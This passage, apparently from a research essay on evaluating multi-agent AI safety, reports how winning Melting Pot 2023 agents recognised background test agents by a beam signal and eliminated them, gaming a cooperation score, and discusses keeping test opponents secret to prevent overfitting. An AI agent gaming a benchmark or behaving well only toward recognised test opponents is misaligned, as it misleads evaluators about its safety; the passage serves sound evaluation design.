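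The winning team used hand-written programs rather than learned policies. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains how these agents recognised each other in a territory-claiming game. At the start, each one turned and fired a harmless beam in a fixed sequence. Any neighbour that did not had to be a background agent, and the winning agents tried to get it within range of their weapons. In one recorded match, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

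The contest was supposed to reward cooperation, but its score counted only the focal agents' reward, and teams with high scores often left the background agents with low rewards. Trivedi and colleagues say that they had not allowed for hand-written programs that exploit the difference between the two groups. They recommend several measures of social welfare, more varied scenarios and a separate ranking for each world, because the top two teams had done very well in some worlds and very badly in others. A safety benchmark should also use test opponents that look like ordinary contestants, because an agent that can recognise the test opponents can behave well towards them alone.

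Melting Pot covers only one part of the protocol. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) states that its test scenarios do not allow learning and that the background agents are not trained to attack a particular contestant. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends testing in unfamiliar social situations to language models, using a text-based simulation.

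### Which opponents should stay secret?

Once a pool of test opponents is public, developers can train against it. This could easily make an agent look safe, because the results in Go show that learning to defend against a fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

Keeping test opponents secret slows overfitting to them but does not prevent it. Before the Melting Pot final, teams had ten days to submit agents, see their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and make changes. Those 12 were then part of the final test. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended, which would let agents fit the secret opponents by training on the public ones.

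Secret opponents make results harder to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether a low safe rate reflects a dangerous agent or a badly built opponent that gave it no safe option. As a compromise, organisers can publish some example opponents and the method for building the rest, keep the final pool secret until the round ends, and then release it with recordings of the matches. They would then need to build a new pool for the next round, which adds work. Organisers should also limit how often teams can see their scores on secret opponents, or use a separate pool for practice.

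Trained attackers need less secrecy. Organisers can publish the training method and computing budget in advance, then train new attackers after every team has submitted its final agent. Teams may run the same method on their own agents beforehand to find weaknesses, but they cannot train against the attackers they will face because those do not exist yet.
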